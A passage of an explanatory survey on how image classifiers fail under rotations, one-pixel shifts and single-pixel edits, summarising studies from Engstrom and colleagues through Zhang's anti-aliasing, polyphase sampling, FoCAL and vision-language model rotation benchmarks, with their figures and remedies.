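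The scores were much lower on CIFAR-10. Even with their best network, which had three convolutional layers, Fawzi and Frossard looked at images with average or lower scores and could hardly tell the original from the transformed copy that changed the label. That network was weak by later standards and misclassified 22.7% of unaltered images. A two-layer network misclassified only slightly more, 25.0%, but had a much lower invariance score. A network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it tolerates rotation.

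### A grid of 775 rotations and shifts

The invariance score is useful for ranking classifiers, but an engineer can't use it to work out how often a camera tilted by 20 degrees will cause an error. Engstrom and colleagues (first version 2017, final version 2019) instead set fixed limits, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. That meant shifts of at most 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet images, which they scaled to 299 by 299.

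Within these limits they tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles spaced 2 degrees apart, 775 in all. They compared this grid search with one random combination, the worst of ten random combinations, and a 200-step search that follows the network's gradients. The classifiers were a small convolutional network for MNIST, a residual network (ResNet) for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

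| Change to each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random combination | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

A single accidental rotation and shift within these limits lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 32 points and the ImageNet network's by about 13. An opponent with 775 tries could fool the CIFAR-10 network on nearly every picture. The true worst-case accuracy may be even lower, because the grid skips the angles and shifts between its points.

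Rotation did more damage than shifting. With rotations alone, worst-case accuracy was 71.0% on MNIST, 24.7% on CIFAR-10 and 45.0% on ImageNet. With shifts alone it was 89.8%, 66.2% and 60.4%. (Even one-pixel shifts can change a network's answer, for reasons connected with subsampling.)

Rotating and shifting images together caused more failures than either change alone. On MNIST, at most 29% of the digits failed under some rotation and about 10% under some shift, so at least 60% survived every rotation alone and every shift alone. Only 26% survived the full grid of combinations. At least a third of all digits therefore failed only when the two changes were combined, and a test that tries each change separately would have missed these failures.

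### Why ten random tries beat a gradient search

When the attack is faint noise, the standard way to find a damaging change is to follow the gradient, and random noise is nearly harmless. For rotations and shifts, random search works better. The gradient search starts from a random combination of rotation and shift and adjusts it step by step to raise the loss. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 of these steps did about as much damage as one random combination, while trying ten random combinations did far more.

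Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss surface. For a few images, they plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift. The plots showed many peaks, most of them too low to change the label. A gradient search climbs the peak it starts on and stops at the top, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction.

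The loss also has local maxima when an attack adds faint noise, but in earlier experiments these had similar values, so the attack could use any of them. The number of dimensions may also matter. A noise attack on a CIFAR-10 image can adjust 3,072 values and has many ways to increase the loss from any point, while an attack that rotates and shifts the image can adjust only three.

Random tries don't depend on the slope of the surface. If 20% of all combinations fool the network on a given image, the chance that ten random ones include at least one that does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only 2% do, the chance is 18%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few harmful combinations, but for a significant minority, a fifth or more of the grid fooled the network. Ten random tries find a harmful combination for most of that minority, but the other images need the full grid.

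The angles that caused errors were also scattered. For each of 50 ImageNet pictures, Engstrom and colleagues marked every angle at which the network failed. The network could fail at one angle, succeed at a slightly larger one and fail again further on. An engineer therefore can't test a vision module at 10, 20 and 30 degrees and assume that it works in between.

### Cropped edges and black corners

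These networks might have failed because part of the object had left the picture, or because of the black triangles that rotation leaves in the corners. In that case, the experiment would be weak evidence about how networks handle tilted objects.

To test the first possibility, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each picture with a black border wide enough to keep all of it in view after any rotation and shift, and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.8% on unaltered pictures and 6.6% on the full grid, so keeping the whole picture in view barely helped. With rotations alone, accuracy was 12.4%, half of the 24.7% without the border. Only the shifts became less harmful, with worst-case accuracy rising from 66.2% to 83.4%, which suggests that cropping had caused part of their damage. On ImageNet, the border lowered worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 15.4%.

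They then replaced the black corners with a mirror image of the picture's edges. In this separate run on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network scored 8.1% on the grid with black corners and 5.4% with mirrored ones, so the black corners weren't the main cause either. The type of corner did matter for networks trained on rotated pictures. One trained with black corners scored 59.9% on the grid when the test pictures also had black corners but 40.6% when they had mirrored ones, so its tolerance to rotation depended partly on the kind of corner it was trained with.

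The border doesn't prevent the blur from interpolation, but a more recent experiment accounts for that too. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) rotated ImageNet photographs by random multiples of 45 degrees, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.0%. They then rotated the pictures back by the known angle, which made them upright again but didn't restore the lost corners or fine detail. Accuracy rose to 70.8%. Cropping and blur therefore accounted for 2.5 of the 24.3 points lost, and orientation for nearly all the rest.

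### Remedies

Engstrom and colleagues tried to fix this with data augmentation, training networks on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. The rotations and shifts were either within the limits of the attack or in a slightly wider range of up to 40 degrees and 13% of the image size. On MNIST this nearly solved the problem, with worst-case accuracy of about 96% to 97%, but it helped much less on photographs.

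A second method used adversarial training. Each time a picture came up in training, the researchers drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran the network on all ten versions and trained it on the one with the highest loss. They sampled at random because a full grid search at every step would have been far too slow and the gradient search was too weak to be useful. Testing ten versions of each picture made training take about six times as long.

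The third method, voting, needs no change to the training. The program makes several copies of the picture, turns each by a random angle of up to 15 degrees and shifts it by a random amount of up to 5%, and returns the label that the network gives most often. This works if most small changes are harmless, because an opponent who finds one bad angle can't control the angles of the copies.

The table compares the methods, with the wider range for all networks trained on altered pictures. "Worst case" is accuracy on the full grid.

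| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary training, voting | 80.4 | 7.9 | 73.2 | 40.2 |
| Random augmentation | 88.8 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 33.9 |
| Random augmentation, voting | 92.5 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 47.0 |
| Worst of ten | 91.0 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 50.2 |
| Worst of ten, voting | 93.4 | 81.5 | 73.4 | 56.2 |

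On ImageNet, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by less than 3 points and lowered accuracy on upright pictures by almost 10. The network did slightly better on randomly tilted pictures than on upright ones, probably because upright pictures had become rare in its training. Training on the worst of ten worked much better. With the narrower range of 30 degrees, it reached 52.8% worst-case accuracy without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures.

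Voting worked best with networks that already tolerated some rotation. With an ordinary MNIST network, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. The copies can add another 15 degrees to an attacker's 30, so some are rotated by 45 degrees, far more than an ordinary network has learned to handle.

The best combination raised worst-case accuracy from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, accuracy was still about 17 points lower at the worst tilt than on upright pictures. Other researchers build tolerance of rotation into a network's structure or prove limits on what a rotation can do.

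The random cropping used in standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gives some protection by accident, because it shows the network objects at slightly different positions. When Engstrom and colleagues left out the cropping, ResNet-50's worst-case accuracy on the full grid dropped from 31.4% to 16.5%.

Adversarial training against faint noise did not protect networks against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, a noise-resistant network labelled 98.7% of unaltered digits correctly but only 1.2% on the grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Shifts hurt it most, cutting its accuracy to 34.1% on their own, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 it scored slightly higher than the ordinary network on the grid, 6.0% against 2.8%, but 12 points lower on unaltered pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues added faint noise to rotated and shifted pictures, the losses in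 accuracy roughly added up, so the noise and the spatial changes seem to exploit largely separate weaknesses.

### Newer classifiers and vision-language models

Newer designs lose less accuracy when images are rotated. Singhal and colleagues rotated images by random multiples of 45 degrees, and ResNet-50 lost about 24 points. A vision transformer lost 21, from 79.4% to 58.8%, and CLIP lost 10, from 77.1% to 67.0%. One in eight of these angles is zero, so the loss on images that were rotated is a little larger. The range of angles is wider than the one Engstrom and colleagues used, and searching for the worst angle instead of picking one at random would lower accuracy further.

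Training on rotated pictures still helps on easier data such as CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 94.9% on upright pictures and 90.1% on randomly rotated ones.

Singhal and colleagues proposed to leave the classifier alone and turn the picture upright first. Their method, FoCAL, makes eight copies of the picture at steps of 45 degrees and gives each a score called its energy, which is lower for more typical pictures:

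E = γ₁ · E_CLIP + γ₂ · E_diffusion

The first term is low when CLIP matches the copy strongly to one of a list of class names. The second is low when Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise from pictures, removes noise from the copy well. Noise is easier to remove from pictures like those in the generator's training data. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the two terms. FoCAL passes the copy with the lowest energy to the classifier. People mostly take and publish upright photographs, so the most typical copy is usually the upright one.

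With this step, accuracy on randomly turned pictures rose from 49.0% to 62.4% for ResNet-50, from 58.8% to 71.2% for the vision transformer and from 67.0% to 73.9% for CLIP. But the step sometimes turns an upright picture the wrong way, which lowered accuracy on upright pictures from 73.3% to 64.4% for ResNet-50 and by about 2 points for CLIP. By these figures, it raises ResNet-50's overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the pictures arrive at a random angle, and CLIP's only if about 22% or more do. A fixed security camera would do better without it. The step is also slow, because the program has to score every copy before classifying the picture. Singhal and colleagues suggest applying it only when a picture looks tilted, and in a preliminary test they could tell upright pictures from turned ones with 95% accuracy.

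Evidence on vision-language models is less direct. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave six such models a picture together with a copy turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and asked which of seven things, such as a dog, a guitar or a house, the pictures showed. On photographs, all six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered correctly every time. But the models also received the upright picture and had only seven answers to choose from, so this is only weak evidence of how they would do with a tilted picture alone.

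Qiu and colleagues also compared the features that four image encoders computed for upright and tilted handwritten or printed characters. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees, then became less similar at larger angles. Those from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, changed the most. An encoder's output therefore depends on the angle, and the rest of the model has to compensate.

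Document reading tests recognition better, since the model receives only the rotated page. *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models that handle both text and images had to extract particular entries from artificial documents rotated by various angles. Accuracy dropped once the rotation passed several tens of degrees and recovered around 180 degrees. Upside-down pages were easier than sideways ones, perhaps because their lines of text are horizontal again.

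### Naming a rotation and predicting its result

Engstrom and colleagues measured networks' failure to recognise a tilted object, such as a dog. Many recent tests with "rotation" in their titles measure a different ability, such as saying that a picture has been turned by 90 degrees or working out what an upright picture would look like after a turn.

The first two can even conflict, because nobody could read the angle from the output of a classifier that is perfectly invariant to rotation. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern consistent with this in vision transformers. It tests the features at each layer on mental-rotation tasks with block figures, text and realistic objects, and the middle layers do better than the final ones. So the angle may be available in the middle layers and largely gone by the final ones.

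Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the second ability in *RotBench*. They showed models 350 photographs, each turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and asked which rotation had been applied. On the larger part of the set, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right for 99% of the upright pictures and 93% of the upside-down ones, but for 69% of those turned by 90 degrees and 19% of those turned by 270. The average of the last two is 44%, about what a model would score if it could see that a picture lay on its side but guessed which way it had been turned.

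Stronger models of that year, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one either. Further training improved accuracy on upside-down pictures, but whenever accuracy at 90 degrees rose, accuracy at 270 degrees fell. People averaged more than 97% on a harder subset, though that figure is somewhat inflated because Niu and colleagues removed pictures that at least two of their three human judges got wrong.

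*On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (Anis, Ali and Sarfraz, 2025) matched altered photographs with descriptions of the alteration and found that CLIP and the similar model SigLIP failed to recognize several kinds of change. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting whether an object had turned, but 39.2% at choosing between coarse ranges for the angle. On that second task, guessing gives 33.3% and people score 88.9%.

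The experiments by Qiu and colleagues show most clearly that naming an object and judging its rotation are separate abilities. They gave models pairs of pictures and asked what the pictures showed and whether rotating the first could produce the second. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, named the object in every pair of photographs but said yes to only 0.5% of the rotated pairs. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0% of these rotations, but only 53.4% when the pictures were printed letters rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. Part of this weakness came from how the models interpreted the question. After two worked examples, GPT-5.2's rate on Malayalam letters rose from 34.0% to 85.1%.

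Being bad at naming an angle matters in practice, even though it isn't a recognition error. With an accurate estimate of its camera's tilt, a system could turn the picture back before classifying it, as FoCAL tries to do. The models in *RotBench* would often have turned sideways pictures the wrong way and left them upside down.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the third ability. Its test set, RotOutBench, includes 342 short strings made of characters that turn into other readable characters when upside down, as a 6 becomes a 9. Nine open models had to read each string, read its rotated version, and predict the rotated version from the original picture alone. The models that read best got over 99% of both the original and rotated strings right, but no model correctly predicted more than 6.1% of the rotated strings.

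A 6 turned upside down looks like an ordinary upright 9, so the rotated pictures contained nothing unusual to recognise, and the high reading scores don't show that the models can read tilted text. When Wang and colleagues gave the models the strings as typed text, the models still had great difficulty predicting the result of the rotation, especially for strings of several characters. The low prediction scores therefore aren't mainly due to vision.

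## Moving an image by one pixel

A one-pixel shift moves the whole picture sideways or vertically by one pixel, so nearly every pixel takes on its neighbour's colour. It exposes a different weakness from a one-pixel edit, which recolours a single pixel. Even a very slight turn of a camera can shift its picture by a pixel. Most convolutional networks subsample, which undoes much of the protection that convolution should give against such shifts.

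### Why subsampling breaks equivariance

A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, meaning that its feature maps shift with the image, except near the edges. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each of the last feature maps with its average over all positions. This average doesn't depend on where the values are, so a convolutional network that used this pooling and never subsampled would give the same answer after any shift, apart from edge effects.

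Subsampling changes this. If a layer keeps every second value of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, starting with the first, the result is 0, 0, 0. After a one-pixel shift the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the result is 1, 1, 1. The average of the kept values jumps from 0 to 1, although the pattern is the same. If the layer first averages each value with its neighbour, both rows give ½, ½, ½, assuming the pattern continues beyond the row.

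Under the sampling theorem, subsampling loses no information only if at least two samples fall within each cycle of the finest repeating pattern. One cycle of the pattern above is two pixels long, so keeping every second pixel leaves only one sample per cycle. With too few samples, a fine pattern turns into a coarser one that was not in the original, as when stripes become solid black or solid white. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films. Blurring before subsampling removes the detail that is too fine for the remaining samples.

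Networks subsample repeatedly, and the factors multiply. After the resolution is halved once, a feature map still moves in step with the image if the shift is a multiple of two pixels. After five halvings, the shift must be a multiple of 32. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the combined subsampling factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network. Its structure therefore guarantees the same answer for only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts.

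### How often the answer changes

To measure the effect, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six trained networks: two versions each of VGG16 and ResNet-50, plus InceptionResNetV2 and DenseNet121. They made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

- **Crop.** They cut a random square out of the photograph and resized it to the network's input size, typically 224 by 224 pixels. For the second image, they moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
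- **Black background.** They shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black canvas of the input size, and then moved it by one pixel.
- **Filled background.** They did the same, but filled the canvas with colours blended from nearby parts of the photograph.
- **Resizing.** They left the small photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel.

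With small photographs on a canvas, the networks changed their answer for up to about 30% of images. With crops, which look more like the training pictures, the rate was 5% to 14%. Sensitivity can also differ between networks of the same design. The ResNet-50 from the software package Keras changed its answer for 29% of images on black backgrounds and 14% of crops, while the one from PyTorch did so for 20% and 6%.

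Each image in these tests got one small change, fixed in advance without searching for a harmful one, so the figures describe accidental failures rather than attacks. They count every change of label, including a switch from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one, so a 30% rate of changed answers doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 30 points. Some labels probably changed because two were nearly tied, but in other examples the probability of the correct class fell sharply after a shift of one pixel.

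### Why training on shifted pictures is not enough

All six networks had trained on random crops, so a picture was as likely to appear in training as the same picture moved by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that this data augmentation makes a network ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble its training pictures, because the training loss doesn't reward invariance on any others. The training pictures are alike because photographers tend to frame their subjects in similar ways.

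Several of their experiments support this. When they varied the photograph's size on the canvas, the rate of changed answers was about 10% for photographs that nearly filled it and about 30% for small ones. They also scored how typical each test picture was by how closely its features matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The rate was close to zero for the most typical pictures and approached 30% for the least typical, even though all were ordinary crops. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on shrunken or enlarged copies became more stable mainly for pictures altered in the same way.

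Networks also tend to be less confident about unusual pictures, and a small disturbance can more easily change an unconfident answer. Confidence did predict which pictures were sensitive to shifts, but apparently less well than similarity to the training pictures did, so low confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A network without subsampling needs no such training. Azulay and Weiss built one for CIFAR-10, and its predictions didn't change under shifts, even for pictures of sizes that weren't in its training data. It was about 80% accurate, as was a similar network with subsampling. But running every layer at full resolution takes too much computation for large photographs. By a later estimate, doing so in one version of VGG would multiply the computation by 4 in the second group of layers and by 256 in the fifth.

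### Blurring before subsampling

That estimate comes from Zhang (2019), *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, which proposes a remedy that needs less computation. Many networks subsample by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Zhang split this into two steps. The network first takes the maximum of neighbouring values at every position, then keeps every second result. Only the first step is equivariant, so Zhang added a blur between the two.

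Max-pooling the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The difference is much smaller if the network blurs the maxima before it subsamples, replacing each with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. The original row then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average.

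Zhang measured consistency, the share of images that get the same label at two randomly chosen positions. On ImageNet, blurring raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. It also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was surprising because blurring discards detail. The two positions could be many pixels apart, so the consistency figures aren't comparable with rates for a one-pixel shift.

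The gain was larger on CIFAR-10, where the consistency of a VGG network trained without shifted pictures rose from 88.1% to 98.1%. Training on shifted pictures alone raised it to 96.6%, and adding the strongest blur raised it to 98.8% but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. That blur also made the network about 12% slower. When Zhang let training adjust the blur, consistency fell, in one case from 98.4% to 97.3%. Ordinary training rewards correct labels but does not directly reward stable answers.

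Blurring only partly fixes the problem. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs placed on a canvas, and a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers. The cause is probably the non-linear step that follows the blurring. In an example from their paper, a single bright point, blurred and subsampled, gives 0, 4, 4, 0 at one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 at the next. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6, so the point is detected only at the second position.

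### Keeping the right samples

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) removed the difference entirely. A layer that keeps every second value in each direction could keep any of four grids, called polyphase components in signal processing, made up of the odd or even rows and the odd or even columns. A one-pixel shift swaps the grids and may move the values within them, but doesn't change those values. An ordinary layer always keeps the grid that starts in the top left corner, so it gets different values after the shift.

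Adaptive polyphase sampling keeps the grid whose values have the greatest Euclidean length. In the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping every other value gives either 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1. The layer picks 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. Later non-linear steps receive the same values in both cases, so they can't reintroduce a difference.

On ImageNet, this raised the consistency of ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The network's structure guarantees this consistency, even before training and on unfamiliar pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, their network stayed at 100%, while a network trained on shifted pictures dropped from 97.8% to 84.9%. Both labelled only about 45% of the upside-down pictures correctly, so a network can be perfectly consistent and still mislabel most pictures.

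In *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022) let the network learn which grid to keep. A small added network scores every grid with the same weights, so each score stays with the grid's contents when the grids swap places. With a mild blur, this also reached 100% consistency on ImageNet, and accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 67.6% for the fixed rule.

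### Wrapping around the edge

All the 100% figures depend on wrap-around shifts. When the picture moves to the right, the column that drops off the right edge reappears on the left. This only rearranges the pixels, so the grids keep exactly the same contents. When a real camera turns, one column leaves the view and a new one enters on the other side. The two pictures therefore contain slightly different information, and the difference at the edge can spread inwards from layer to layer.

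Chaman and Dokmanić tested both kinds of shift on CIFAR-10, moving images by up to 3 pixels. For the ordinary shifts, they added a black border and cropped the result at random. The table gives the consistency of ResNet-18 in per cent. None of these networks saw shifted images in training.

| Subsampling | Wrap-around shifts | Ordinary shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Strong blur | 98.2 | 95.1 |
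| Adaptive polyphase | 100 | 95.1 |
| Adaptive polyphase and strong blur | 100 | 96.3 |

With ordinary shifts, the polyphase method did no better than the strong blur. Results were similar on ImageNet, where Rojas-Gomez and colleagues shifted a crop window across larger photographs. Consistency for ResNet-50 was 89.2% with standard subsampling, 90.9% with a blur, and 91.4% with both a blur and learned grid selection. For the larger ResNet-101, adding the selection step made classification about a fifth slower than with the blur alone.

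Later proofs of shift invariance often have the same restriction. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) replace subsampling with a layer that summarises the feature map using smooth, wave-like functions centred on the map's largest value. They report 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and two other collections of small images, but their theorem covers only shifts that wrap around.

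### Camera shifts in large pretrained models

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a turning camera by scaling ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cutting out a window of 224 by 224 and moving the window by up to one pixel in each direction. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stayed in view at every window position.

They checked both the label and the features the model computes it from, because other programs often use these features directly. For each window position, they found which of about 1,300 other pictures of the same class had the most similar features. If moving the window changed which picture was the closest match, they counted the features as changed.

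The models included OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, the encoder trained without labels from the rotation tests. They also included AFC, a convolutional network designed to withstand wrap-around shifts, even by fractions of a pixel. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which the result changed.

| Model | Nearest picture, worst shift | Label, worst shift | Label, random shift |
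|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 43.0 | 14.6 | 5.6 |
| DINOv2 | 37.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| AFC | 10.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

A one-pixel shift can change the features of about 40% of images in large pretrained models, and of about 10% in a network built to be shift-proof (the paper's abstract gives 11%). These are not error rates, because with 1,300 pictures of the same class to choose from, two can be almost equally close, and a tiny change in the features then determines which is closer. Labels changed far less often. For DINOv2, the worst shift changed 6.6% of labels and a random shift changed 2.4%.

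The size of the training set didn't determine how stable a model's labels were either. OpenCLIP's labels were no more stable than those of ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet. AFC's labels were the most stable of the four, although its accuracy, 74.9%, was 9 points below DINOv2's. AFC's design also helped with camera shifts, which its guarantee doesn't cover.

### Choosing a stable crop

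Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Before classification, a program scores every 140 by 140 pixel window in the 224 by 224 picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the model. After a one-pixel shift, the picture still contains nearly all the same windows, each moved by one pixel. The same window usually scores highest again, so the model receives exactly the same pixels.

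The scoring rule doesn't have to find the object, as long as it always gives the same pixels the same score. One version multiplies the window by a fixed pattern of random numbers. Another uses a pattern with a centre that contrasts with its surroundings, which favours distinct regions. The choice can change only if the winning window lies near the edge or a newly visible window beats it. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the share of pictures whose answer no shift of up to Δ pixels can change is at least

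((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

where n is the width of the picture and k the width of the window. For n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, it drops to 42%.

In practice the method did better than this minimum. With the contrasting pattern, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest picture for 4.9% of photographs instead of 37.6%, and its label for 1.2% instead of 6.6%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. ConvNeXt-T, a smaller convolutional network, lost about 5 points, probably because it performed less well when given only part of the picture.

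Choosing the window from a wider picture could avoid much of this loss. Shifman and Weiss expect no drop in accuracy if the program picks a 224-pixel window from a 256-pixel picture, but by their formula the guarantee for one-pixel shifts would then be only 78%. The method also assumes shifts by whole pixels, and a turning camera rarely moves the picture by a whole number of pixels.

### Fractions of a pixel

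After a half-pixel shift, each new value is a blend of old ones, so none of the four grids has the same contents as before. The guarantee of polyphase sampling then no longer holds, even when the picture wraps around. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) addresses this in a vision transformer. Transformers have a similar problem because cutting a picture into patches 16 pixels wide amounts to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time.

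The new model modifies XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers, to remove aliasing wherever it arose. It shrinks the picture in several small steps and filters out fine detail before each one. For each non-linear operation, it enlarges the feature map, applies the operation, filters the result and shrinks it again, which removes most of the fine detail that the operation creates. XCiT's way of relating patches to one another was already suitable because its weights come from sums over the whole picture, which don't change when the picture moves.

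For the small version of the model, consistency under wrap-around shifts rose from 91.4% to 99.5% for whole pixels and from 89.8% to 99.4% for half pixels. A polyphase version of the same transformer reached 100% for whole pixels and 94.0% for half pixels. When an opponent could choose any whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction, the small model's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.3%. Its accuracy on unshifted pictures fell slightly, from 82.0% to 81.8%.

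When Michaeli and Soudry simulated camera movement, the model also kept more of its accuracy than the original, the polyphase version and three other transformers. But training took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the original and 98 for the polyphase version. Most of the extra time was spent enlarging and shrinking the feature maps.

### Averaging over positions

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tried to make VGG-16 less sensitive to shifts while using fewer parameters. The network's layers after the last convolution have a separate weight for every position, so they can respond differently when a feature moves. The researchers replaced most of these layers with global average pooling, and in one variant also fed averages from earlier layers into the final classifier.

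They trained the variants on 160 ImageNet classes and tested them with shifts of up to 50 pixels. They tiled copies of each picture to avoid black borders, so the shifts in effect wrapped around. Compared with centred pictures, shifted ones lowered the original network's accuracy by 9 points on average, the variant with earlier averages by 5, and the simpler variant by 6. The simpler variant had 82,080 trainable weights instead of 5.2 million, and its average accuracy was slightly higher than the original's (66.4% compared with 64%).

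The averaging reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the network still subsampled before it averaged. In a separate test on MNIST, accuracy peaked whenever the digit had moved by a multiple of the pooling block's width, as expected from aliasing.

The change didn't help with rotation. All versions lost accuracy as Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated the pictures by up to 20 degrees, and the original network held up better than the two variants that had handled shifts best. Averaging discards a feature's position, but it can't make up for convolution's lack of equivariance to rotation.

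## Changing the colour of one pixel

A one-pixel edit can change the red, green and blue values of a single pixel by any amount, but leaves the rest of the image alone. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often such an edit changes a convolutional network's answer. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already changed labels with single pixels, but only as a step towards an attack that altered about 30. Su and colleagues' best-known success rates, 64% to 73%, come from pictures that were partly damaged before the attack. On ordinary test pictures, the rates were 23% to 35%.

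### Searching 17 billion edits

Attacks with faint noise may alter every pixel but only slightly. Su and colleagues set the opposite limit, on the number of pixels:

maximise f_adv(x + e) subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1

Here x is the picture, e is the change, f_adv is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong class, and ‖e‖₀ is the number of pixels changed. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can minimise the probability of the correct class instead.

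A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³ colours, which makes about 17 billion possible edits. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by combining them. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search works like this:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
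2. For each candidate, pick three members of the population, a, b and c, and form a new candidate, a + 0.5 × (b − c).
3. Apply the new edit to the picture and run the network. Keep the new candidate if it does better than the old one it is paired with, and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, stopping early once the attack has clearly succeeded.

Suppose a is (10, 12, 200, 40, 60), a reddish dot in column 10 and row 12, b is (20, 8, 250, 100, 30) and c is (14, 10, 150, 120, 90). Half the difference between b and c is (3, −1, 50, −10, −30). Adding this to a gives the new candidate (13, 11, 250, 30, 30), a brighter red dot three columns to the right and one row up.

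Su and colleagues print the rule with a plus sign between b and c, but the standard rule subtracts c from b, hence "differential". The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. Positions in a CIFAR-10 picture average about 16, so adding half of b and half of c to a would give an average of about 32, and many of the new dots would fall outside the picture.

The subtraction also adjusts the step size during the search. Early on, the candidates are scattered and their differences are large, so the search jumps around the picture. As the candidates gather around promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search makes finer changes. Each new candidate competes with only one old one, so the search can keep candidates in several promising places at once.

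This black-box attack uses the network's class probabilities. It tries at most 40,000 new edits in 100 rounds, about one in every 430,000 possible edits, so a failed search doesn't prove that a picture has no harmful pixel.

### Two versions of CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks: VGG16, Network in Network, and AllConv, which consists almost entirely of convolutional layers. They took test pictures from the competition website Kaggle and from the original CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

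| Test pictures and goal | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, any wrong label | 68.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Kaggle, one chosen wrong label | 19.8 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
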